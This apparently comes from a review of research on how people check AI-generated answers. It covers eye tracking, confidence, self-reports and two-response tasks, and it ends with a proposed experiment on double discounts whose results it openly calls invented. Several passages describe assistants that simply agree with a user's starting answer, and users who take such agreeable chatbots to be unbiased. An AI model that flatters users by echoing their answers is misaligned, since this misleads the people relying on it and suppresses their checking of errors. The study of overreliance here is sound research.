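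Someone who looks at an answer for longer is not necessarily checking it more carefully. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies, treats longer viewing as evidence of comprehension, trust or mental effort only when other measures support that interpretation. The experts who read heart traces rested their eyes on fewer points than other people, presumably because they knew where to look.

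Gaze is more informative when combined with a test of whether people found the errors. The review of research on heart traces describes an experiment in which people used a checklist to verify their interpretation. They corrected more errors with it (0.27 per trace, compared with 0.04), and eye tracking showed that they examined the trace more closely. Eye movements would be less useful for the double discount, because a shopper can work out 30% of $80 while looking elsewhere.

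### Confidence

People might check less when they are confident in the AI, and perhaps more when they are confident in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested how both kinds of confidence relate to the use of advice. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after planning each one. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from the AI's advice, and counted how often people included that step in their own plans.

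In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it 81% of the time. They were more likely to ask when they were confident in the AI and less likely when they were confident in themselves. People who had seen the advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who hadn't. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include the step.

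In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and removed three steps instead of one. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, while people without it included 25%. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, perhaps because people could no longer choose whether to see the advice. This time, people who were more confident in themselves included more of the missing steps, but confidence in the AI still made no detectable difference.

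Colombatto and colleagues call the inclusion of missing steps "response verification", but it is an uncertain measure of checking. People without advice had nothing to verify, and most of them didn't think of the steps either, so someone could examine the advice carefully and still not notice the gaps. In the second experiment, the link between self-confidence and including the missing steps was about as strong without advice as with it, so confident people may just have been better planners. The comparison between the groups is more convincing, because it suggests that seeing an incomplete list made people less likely to think of the missing steps.

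Confidence also changes in response to the advice. Random assignment to receive advice increased people's confidence in the AI. The researchers say it increased self-confidence too, but the evidence is weaker. Average self-confidence after the task was about the same in both groups, and advice seemed to raise it among people who started out less confident and lower it among those who started out more confident.

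A high rating is weak evidence of how someone checked an answer they accepted. They may have done the sum and got the same result, or found the answer fluent and thought no further. As with response times, comparing one person's ratings of the right and wrong answers they accept is more useful.

### Self-reports

People can describe things that logs don't record, such as a doubt or a decision not to check, but they may not know how they usually behave. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people that compared what people expected of AI on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with what happened. One group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, but another group, who did the tasks, used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%.

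People also expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted quite accurately how long the tasks would take without AI, but they expected them to take 43 seconds with it, when they actually took 86. People spent about 38 of those seconds processing the reply. They may have thought mainly about how quickly the assistant would answer and forgotten the work they would still have to do. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

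Experience didn't seem to correct the mistake. People who did their first two tasks with AI used it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who did the first two alone. The AI group was also less likely to agree that the later tasks were faster to do without it.

If people misjudge how much they will use AI, they could also misjudge how often they check it. But Yu and colleagues didn't ask about checking, and they compared some people's predictions with other people's behaviour. They also asked about preferences for future tasks, and those answers may be less accurate than memories of recent tasks. Their results are a reason to be cautious about survey answers but don't show how far to adjust them.

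People can report only the errors and lapses they noticed. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of respondents said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Someone who never checks might well report fewer errors than someone who checks carefully.

Asking people about a specific answer is better than asking about their habits, but they may still describe very different checks in the same words. One participant with high overreliance told Liu and colleagues, "After a rough review, the summary content is basically consistent with the article." This person evidently believed they had checked the summary, but they may have compared several sentences with the article, or just skimmed and felt that the summary was about right.

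### Thinking aloud

A researcher can avoid relying on people's memory by asking them to say what they are thinking as they read an answer, but this could change how they check. For example, a shopper might read that 20% off followed by another 30% off is 50% off in total. A feeling that this is right has no steps to describe, so a shopper who has to talk may start to look for some: "Twenty per cent off, then another thirty, so that's thirty per cent off the... oh, the lower price." The shopper has now checked deliberately, but might not have done so in silence. Asking people to explain each judgement seems more likely to have this effect than asking them to say whatever comes to mind.

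Talking could also make deliberate checking harder, because finding words and remembering the $80 both take up working memory. When Liu and colleagues tried the method in a pilot, participants stopped talking when unsupervised, and supervision seemed to increase their cognitive load. The researchers therefore left it out of the main experiment. They also asked participants to explain their actions afterwards, but participants mostly repeated what they had done without giving reasons.

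Researchers who ask people to think aloud while checking should also test a group that works silently. If the people who think aloud catch more errors or take much longer, their commentary describes a different process from the one the silent group used. If the two groups perform alike, the commentary is more believable, although it may still leave out intuitive checks.

### Distinguishing the three shoppers

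Suppose shoppers judge a series of AI answers about double discounts. Some answers are right, some just add the two percentages (50% for discounts of 20% and 30%), and a few are absurd (85% for the same discounts). The shoppers have an on-screen notepad, rate their confidence in each answer and say afterwards how they judged it. Each state of checking should produce a different combination of results.

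| Measure | No check | Intuitive check | Deliberate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left after reading | Short, even for 85% | Short for 50%, perhaps longer for 85% | Longer when the sum is harder |
| Notepad | Empty | Empty | Often shows working, such as $80 and then $56 |
| Decision | Accepts 85% | Usually rejects 85% but may accept 50% | Depends on the result of the working |
| Confidence | Similar for every answer | Lower for answers that seem odd | Depends on whether the working agrees with the answer |
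| Report afterwards | Can't say why the answer seemed right | "It looked about right" | Describes the steps |

No single row is enough to show how someone checked. An empty notepad fits all three states, because people can do the sum in their heads. A shopper who accepts 85% after a long pause may have been looking at their phone, but if they also wrote down $80 and then made a mistake with the second discount, they were checking deliberately and got it wrong. Combining the rows also helps with the experienced stock pricer, who would reject 50% as quickly as 85%, write nothing down and perhaps say that 85% was obviously too high.

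A check is hardest to classify when a shopper deliberates for only two seconds before rejecting the answer. The short response time and empty notepad make the check look intuitive, and the shopper may well say that the answer just seemed wrong. To find out whether the check was deliberate, an experimenter would have to occupy the shopper's working memory and see whether they still caught the error.

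## Which experiments could separate intuitive from deliberate checking?

Psychologists who study reasoning have a standard procedure for separating intuition from deliberation, called the two-response task. People answer the same question twice, first under conditions that hamper deliberation and then without constraint. For example, a shopper could first judge the assistant's answer of 50% while trying to remember a pattern of dots, which leaves her little room to keep $80 in mind and take 30% off it. If she still rejects the answer, she probably did so intuitively. If she accepts it at first and changes her mind once she can forget the dots, deliberation probably made the difference.

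### How the two-response task works

In the original version, from 2011, Thompson and colleagues relied on instructions alone to make the first answer quick, and some participants may have thought about it anyway. Thompson and colleagues did ask them to confirm that it really had come to mind first, but people may not know. Bago and De Neys therefore tried adding a deadline and a memory load. Later studies usually impose both on the first answer and lift both for the second. With the problem about the boxers and the IT technicians, a trial of that kind runs like this:

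1. Four dots appear in a three-by-three grid for two seconds, and the participant has to remember where they are.
2. The problem appears one short sentence at a time. The last sentence gives the numbers of boxers and technicians, and the two possible answers appear with it.
3. The participant has three seconds to answer. After two, the screen turns yellow as a warning.
4. The participant rates their confidence from 0 to 100 and picks out the dot pattern from four similar ones.
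5. The problem appears again, and the participant takes as long as they like over a final answer and a second confidence rating.

When Bago and De Neys combined the deadline with the memory load, they made people remember the dots until after the final answer, so the load hampered that answer as well as the first.

Nobody knows how many seconds of thought make an answer deliberate, so Bago and De Neys based the deadline on reading time. They asked 52 other people to read the problems without solving them and click on any answer. This took an average of 2.9 seconds for the problems about proportions and 2.6 for the syllogisms, so they set the deadline at three seconds. That leaves hardly any time to reason after reading the problem. The method works only with short texts. Earlier researchers used longer descriptions and needed a 12-second deadline, which leaves plenty of time to think.

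Half of the problems were controls without a conflict. The control version of the boxer problem has 995 boxers and five technicians, so the description and the numbers both point to a boxer. As with the marble trays, people who get the conflict version wrong but are less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control have probably sensed the conflict.

Each conflict problem can produce four patterns of answers. These are the averages across the four experiments:

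| First answer | Final answer | Problems about proportions | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Only the second row shows cases where deliberation corrected an error. Among the correct final answers, 75% on the problems about proportions and 88% on the syllogisms were already correct at the first response. People could have guessed many first answers correctly because there were only two options, but guessers would have done equally well on the control problems. There, people answered correctly both times in 91% of cases for proportions and 73% for syllogisms.

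*Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow* (Voudouri, Bago and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the Stroop task, a much simpler task in which people name the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. Participants had to give a first answer within three quarters of a second while remembering six digits. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time. The deadline was a quarter of the one for the boxer problem, so a deadline for judging AI answers would need its own reading test.

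### Two responses to news headlines

In most of this research, people solve a problem themselves, but Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked people to judge claims that someone else had made, which is closer to checking an AI answer. In their main experiment, 1,012 people saw 16 real headlines from social media, half of them false, and said whether each described something that had actually happened. Most participants answered twice, first within seven seconds (the average reading time in a separate test) while remembering the positions of five dots in a four-by-four grid. The others answered once, with no time limit or memory task.

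When people had time to think, they believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones. Deliberation therefore improved their judgement rather than just making them more suspicious, whether or not a headline suited their politics. People were more likely to believe headlines that favoured their own party, but this bias was no stronger in their final answers than in their first ones. If they had used the extra time for motivated reasoning, the bias should have grown.

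This is good evidence that deliberation can help people reject false claims, though the participants believed few of the false headlines to begin with. The implications for agreeable assistants are less clear, because a headline may happen to suit a reader's politics but isn't a reply to something the reader has just said.

### What deadlines and memory loads do to people

Researchers use deadlines and loads on the assumption that they hamper deliberation and leave intuition alone. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, tested this for time limits. They gave 598 people six questions with tempting wrong answers. One group had no constraint, another had 30 seconds per question, and a third had to wait a minute before answering. Their statistical estimates imply these rates:

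| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 30-second limit | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| One-minute wait | 49% | 39% | 12% |

The time limit reduced right answers, as expected if it hampered deliberation. But if people had fallen back on intuition, they should have given more of the tempting answers, and they made more of the other mistakes instead. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that hurried people may have been confused, and also consider that the tempting answers may be a poor measure of intuition. Thirty seconds is also long enough to start a calculation and get it wrong, so a three-second deadline might have a different effect.

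Memory loads may have the opposite problem and disrupt deliberation too little. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people tried to tell real voices from cloned ones, with or without a second task that made them keep track of the previous item in a series. They were right 66% of the time with the second task and 68% without it. Perhaps people recognise cloned voices intuitively, or perhaps the second task left them enough working memory to deliberate. To decide between these, the researchers could have checked whether the load was heavy enough by testing whether it impaired a task that certainly needs working memory, such as multiplying two-digit numbers.

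Researchers often discard trials on which people under a heavy load forget the dots, because they may have ignored the memory task and concentrated on the question. Bago, Rand and Pennycook had planned to do this, but they found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test remembered the dots slightly better. Discarding the failed trials would have left a more reflective sample, so they kept those trials.

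### Has anyone tried this with AI advice?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judge the same AI answer twice, first under cognitive load or a short deadline and then without either constraint, though a few studies come close.

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) showed 34 people pictures obscured by visual noise and asked them to choose one of four labels within six seconds. Participants then saw an AI's label, which was right 80% of the time, and chose again. Electrodes on the scalp measured their mental workload. Participants relied on the AI about the right amount for pictures that took little effort, and too much for demanding ones. However, they gave their first answers before seeing the AI's label, so those answers can't show how they judged the AI at a glance.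 The workload also came from the pictures, and a noisier picture makes the AI's mistakes harder to see however much working memory someone has free.

The same problem will affect *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August. Cao plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight tasks each, varying how difficult the task is and whether the AI's recommendation is correct. The public description doesn't mention a separate memory task or a quick first answer. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), people playing an online trust game received advice from ChatGPT or another participant. The "load" was a time limit, and it always applied to the second half of the game, when people were also more practised and perhaps more tired.

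### A proposed experiment

The experiment described from here on is a proposal that nobody has run, and all its results are invented. Participants judge a series of AI answers to short sums, such as the total discount on a coat. Each trial has four steps:

1. The participant sees a pattern of dots to remember.
2. The question, a starting answer and the assistant's answer appear together, in as few words as possible: "20% off, then 30% off. Your starting answer: 50%. Assistant: 50%."
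3. The participant accepts or rejects the assistant's answer before a short deadline, rates their confidence and picks out the dot pattern.
4. The same screen returns with no time limit, a calculator and a page that explains how successive discounts work. The participant types the figure they now believe is right.

The researchers assign the starting answer at random to spread ability evenly across the conditions. If participants supplied their own answers, the ones who started with a wrong answer would mostly be worse at sums, so an assistant that agreed with everyone would make most of its mistakes with the people least able to spot them.

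Participants type a figure in the last step because the correct one is hard to guess. Someone who rejects 50% on a vague suspicion is unlikely to arrive at 44% by luck. In the quick decision, some people may reject any answer that differs from their starting one. To correct for this, the researchers can take the share of wrong answers that people reject when the answer differs from their own, and subtract the share of right answers they reject in the same case. If those shares are 35% and 25%, only ten percentage points reflect detection of errors.

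In the control questions, both discounts come off the original price, so 50% is correct. If participants immediately accept 50% in both versions but are less confident when it is wrong, they have sensed the error without acting on it. If they are equally confident in both, they probably haven't noticed the error.

Some participants will miss the error because they don't understand double discounts, however long they think. To estimate how many, the researchers could borrow an idea from Trattner, who distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying the assistant from "check-requiring" tasks, which they can't. One group would have to say, before judging the assistant's answer, which of three changes would alter the total discount:

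- The coat costs $200 instead of $100.
- The 30% comes off before the 20%.
- Both discounts come off the original price.

Only the last one would, and you can't tell that from the assistant's "50%". The share of errors this group finds is roughly the most these participants could find by checking. If this group finds 60% and everyone else finds 20%, most of the missed errors come from a failure to check rather than a lack of knowledge.

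### Why the questions need at least three possible answers

Suppose the only options are 44% and 50%, and the assistant wrongly says 50%. Participants whose initial answer matched the assistant's were also wrong, while those whose initial answer differed had chosen 44%, which is correct. That could be why participants who face disagreement catch the error more often.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people made a two-way decision about pairs of faces, and some of them saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted their own. They kept their first decision in 84% of contradictions when the AI was wrong, but in only 41% when it was right. Careful checking of the AI's verdict could explain this difference, but so could confidence in their first decision. With two options, people whom a wrong AI contradicts must have been right, and they may have been surer of themselves because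 those pairs were easier. The researchers suggest trying the method with more than two options.

A third option for the coat could be 56%, the share of the price still to pay, which a shopper might mistake for the discount. The possible combinations include these:

| Starting answer | Assistant's answer | Does it agree? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| 56% | 50% | No | No |
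| 56% | 44% | No | Yes |
| 44% | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| 44% | 50% | No | No |

The main comparison is between the top two rows. The participant starts with a wrong answer in each, and the assistant gives the same wrong answer in both rows, but it matches the participant's answer in only one. This comparison needs more than two answer options, because with two, a wrong assistant can disagree only with a participant who started with the right answer, as in the bottom row. When the assistant is right, it can agree only with a participant who also started right, so even with many options the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of a correct starting answer.

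Participants may feel no attachment to a starting answer that a computer assigned at random, so they may not feel flattered when the assistant agrees with it or hurt when it disagrees. The experiment could then underestimate the effect of agreement and miss motivated reasoning entirely. Researchers could add a group who work out their own starting answers, have the assistant agree or disagree with them at random, and compare only the participants who started with a wrong answer. If agreement suppresses checking much more among people who worked out their own answers than among those who were assigned one, commitment probably matters. This comparison is less secure than the main one because the two groups may also differ in ability.

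### Did the assistant see the answer?

When an assistant agrees with a user's starting answer, the user might check less because they treat the agreement as evidence or because it feels reassuring. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling half the participants that the assistant saw their answer before replying and the other half that it did not. Agreement is better evidence when the assistant hadn't seen the answer, so if people treat it as evidence, it should reduce checking more in the second group. If it reduces checking equally in both groups, it acts as a reassuring cue.

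The researchers could avoid lying in the message by putting every question to the assistant twice, once with the starting answer and once without, and using only the questions on which it gave the same reply both times. All participants would then see the same replies, whatever they read about the assistant.

The starting answers also have to be worth something. If they were drawn evenly from the three options, agreement would tell participants nothing, because an independent assistant that is right 70% of the time would still be right 70% of the time when it happened to agree. Suppose instead that half of the starting answers are right, that participants know this, and that errors are spread evenly over the two wrong options. The starting answer and the assistant are both right in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of cases, and they share the same error in 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5%. When they agree, the chance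 that the assistant is right is

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.075) = 82%

When they disagree, it is 61%. A participant who understood this would have good reason to check less after independent agreement.

Many participants may not understand that an assistant's agreement is weaker evidence when it has seen their answer. Rathje and colleagues found that people thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased, so participants might believe the assistant was giving its honest opinion when it was only repeating theirs. They would then check equally little whether or not it had seen their answer, which would look like a response to a cue even though they were treating agreement as evidence. To test for this, the researchers can ask participants at the end how likely the assistant was to be right when it agreed with them, both when it had seen their answer and when it hadn't. People who rate agreement as less reliable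 when the assistant had seen their answer, but check it no more often, are responding to a cue. People who rate both the same have misjudged the evidence, and an explanation might help them.

### Raising the stakes after a run of right answers

Someone who has stopped checking AI answers may have decided that it isn't worth the effort or may have just fallen out of the habit. To find out which, researchers can make checking worthwhile again and see how quickly the person resumes it.

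In this test, participants hear that the assistant is right 80% of the time. They judge 15 answers for 5 cents each, learning after each one that the assistant was right. If they give the initial figure as much weight as ten answers, they should now think that the assistant is (8 + 15) / 25 = 92% reliable. Assume that a check finds 70% of errors and takes 20 seconds, worth about 7 cents to the participant. At 5 cents a question, a check saves only 0.08 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.28 cents on average, so a sensible person stops checking. The researchers then announce that each remaining question is worth $2. A check now saves about 11 cents on average, so it is worth the time.

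If people delegate by reasoning, those who had stopped checking should open the calculator on the first $2 question and keep using it. If habit keeps them from checking, they should resume later, perhaps over several questions or only after they discover a mistake. The first prediction holds only if the new stakes are high enough to make checking worthwhile. At 50 cents a question, a check would save less than 3 cents, so skipping it would still be sensible.

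An announcement can also make people more alert, whatever it says. A comparison group should see an equally prominent message that changes nothing important, such as that the remaining questions will be about shoes. If that group also starts checking, the interruption probably caused the checking. If the $2 group checks once or twice and then stops while the stakes are still high, that too looks more like a burst of alertness than a considered decision.

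Both groups receive the same feedback throughout, so this test, unlike Shaw and Nave's, can isolate the effect of money.

### What each account predicts

The table gives invented detection rates for wrong answers under the four accounts of how users judge an AI answer. The participant always starts with a wrong answer, which the assistant hasn't seen unless otherwise noted. Rates for quick decisions subtract the rate at which people reject right answers. The other rates are the share of people who type the correct figure.

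| Situation | Deliberate correction | Intuitive error detection | Reasoned delegation | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, quick decision under load | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Agrees, with time | 15% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Disagrees, quick decision under load | 10% | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| Disagrees, with time | 50% | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Agrees, with time, saw the starting answer | 15% | 45% | 40% | 10% |
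| Agrees, with time, stakes just raised | 20% | 45% | 50% | 10% |

If people correct errors deliberately, extra time helps a great deal when the assistant disagrees and very little when it agrees. If people detect errors intuitively, they catch most of the errors they will ever catch by the end of the quick decision. Only reasoned delegation predicts a large rise in the last two rows, because it is the only account in which people work out what agreement and money are worth.

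Motivated reasoning is the only account in which more time makes people worse at detecting wrong answers. On this account, when the assistant disagrees with them, people reject its wrong answer only to defend their own. The figures depend on participants caring about their starting answer, so the group who supplied their own would be the fairest test. Given what Bago, Rand and Pennycook found with headlines, a fall in detection over time would be rather surprising for sums, but it might well happen with questions about a quarrel.

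The results could also reflect a mixture of different kinds of users. In the reasoning experiments, a participant showed the same pattern of answers on average on 85% of the conflict problems about proportions and 74% of the syllogisms. If users of AI are similarly consistent, a detection rate of 45% could mean that almost half of them catch nearly every wrong answer and the rest catch almost none. A group average would hide this, so each participant should judge enough wrong answers to show which pattern they follow.

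### How many participants the experiment needs

Suppose that people detect 50% of wrong answers when the assistant disagrees and 40% when it agrees, and that each participant contributes one wrong answer. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people in each group must be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

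The comparison therefore needs about 770 people, and many more if the effect is smaller. The 30-second limit in the experiment by Bilancini and colleagues lowered the share of right answers by about six percentage points. Detecting a drop of that size with one answer per person would take about 970 people in each group.

Testing whether agreement matters more when the assistant hasn't seen the starting answer means comparing two differences, so the uncertainty from all four groups adds up. If the two differences are ten points apart and all the rates are between 40% and 50%, the bracket in the formula roughly doubles, and each group needs about 770 people. Testing for this interaction therefore takes about 3,080 people, four times as many as testing for a ten-point difference between two groups.

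If agreement is only a cue, the two differences should be equal. But failing to find a gap between them doesn't prove that there is none. The experiment needs about 840 people per cell to show with 80% power that any gap is smaller than ten points, assuming there is no true gap.

Asking each person to judge more wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally. If a person's judgements of different wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5, four of them carry as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones. The simple comparison would then need about 240 people per group instead of 385. If each person judged every wrong answer the same way, extra questions would add nothing to the comparison.

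### Objections and remedies

People under load may miss errors because they couldn't take in the assistant's answer, and such misses would be weak evidence of how they check answers they have read. Long replies make this problem worse. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct, without a second task. The paper acknowledges that longer answers still took more time and effort to read, so the effects of length and mental load were confounded. The proposed experiment therefore keeps the reply to a single figure. It should also include a few absurd answers, such as 85%, and sometimes ask which figure the assistant gave. If people under load still reject 85%, still accept 50% on the control questions and can repeat what the assistant said, they have read the answer.

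A related problem is that the quick decision may change what people do next. Being asked the same question twice could suggest to people that the answer is wrong and prompt a check they would not otherwise have made. It could also discourage a check. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) points out that people like to be consistent and may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given. A control group that answers only once, with unlimited time, would address both problems.

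Bago, Rand and Pennycook included a one-answer group, and their results suggest that people sometimes keep their first answer to stay consistent. For politically neutral headlines and those that went against a participant's party, people who answered once told true from false better than people who answered twice did in their final answers. In the proposed experiment, if the one-answer group finds 30% of the errors and the two-answer group finds 40% with unlimited time, being asked twice has prompted some checking. The one-answer group would then give the better estimate of what people do when nobody interrupts them.

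The last objection is that the assistant is wrong too often. One that gets 30% of sums wrong is much less accurate than those people use at home, so participants may become warier than usual. The same criticism applies to studies of professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice.

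To test whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the researchers could add groups for whom only one answer in 20 is wrong, with the wrong answer placed at random in the second half of the series. Each person would see only one wrong answer, so each group would need the full 385 people, who would make 7,700 judgements to produce 385 useful ones. These groups would add little to the test of whether the assistant saw the starting answer. When an independent assistant is right 95% of the time, its answer is 97% likely to be right if it agrees with the starting answer and 93% likely if it disagrees, so even a perfectly logical participant would have little reason to treat the two differently.
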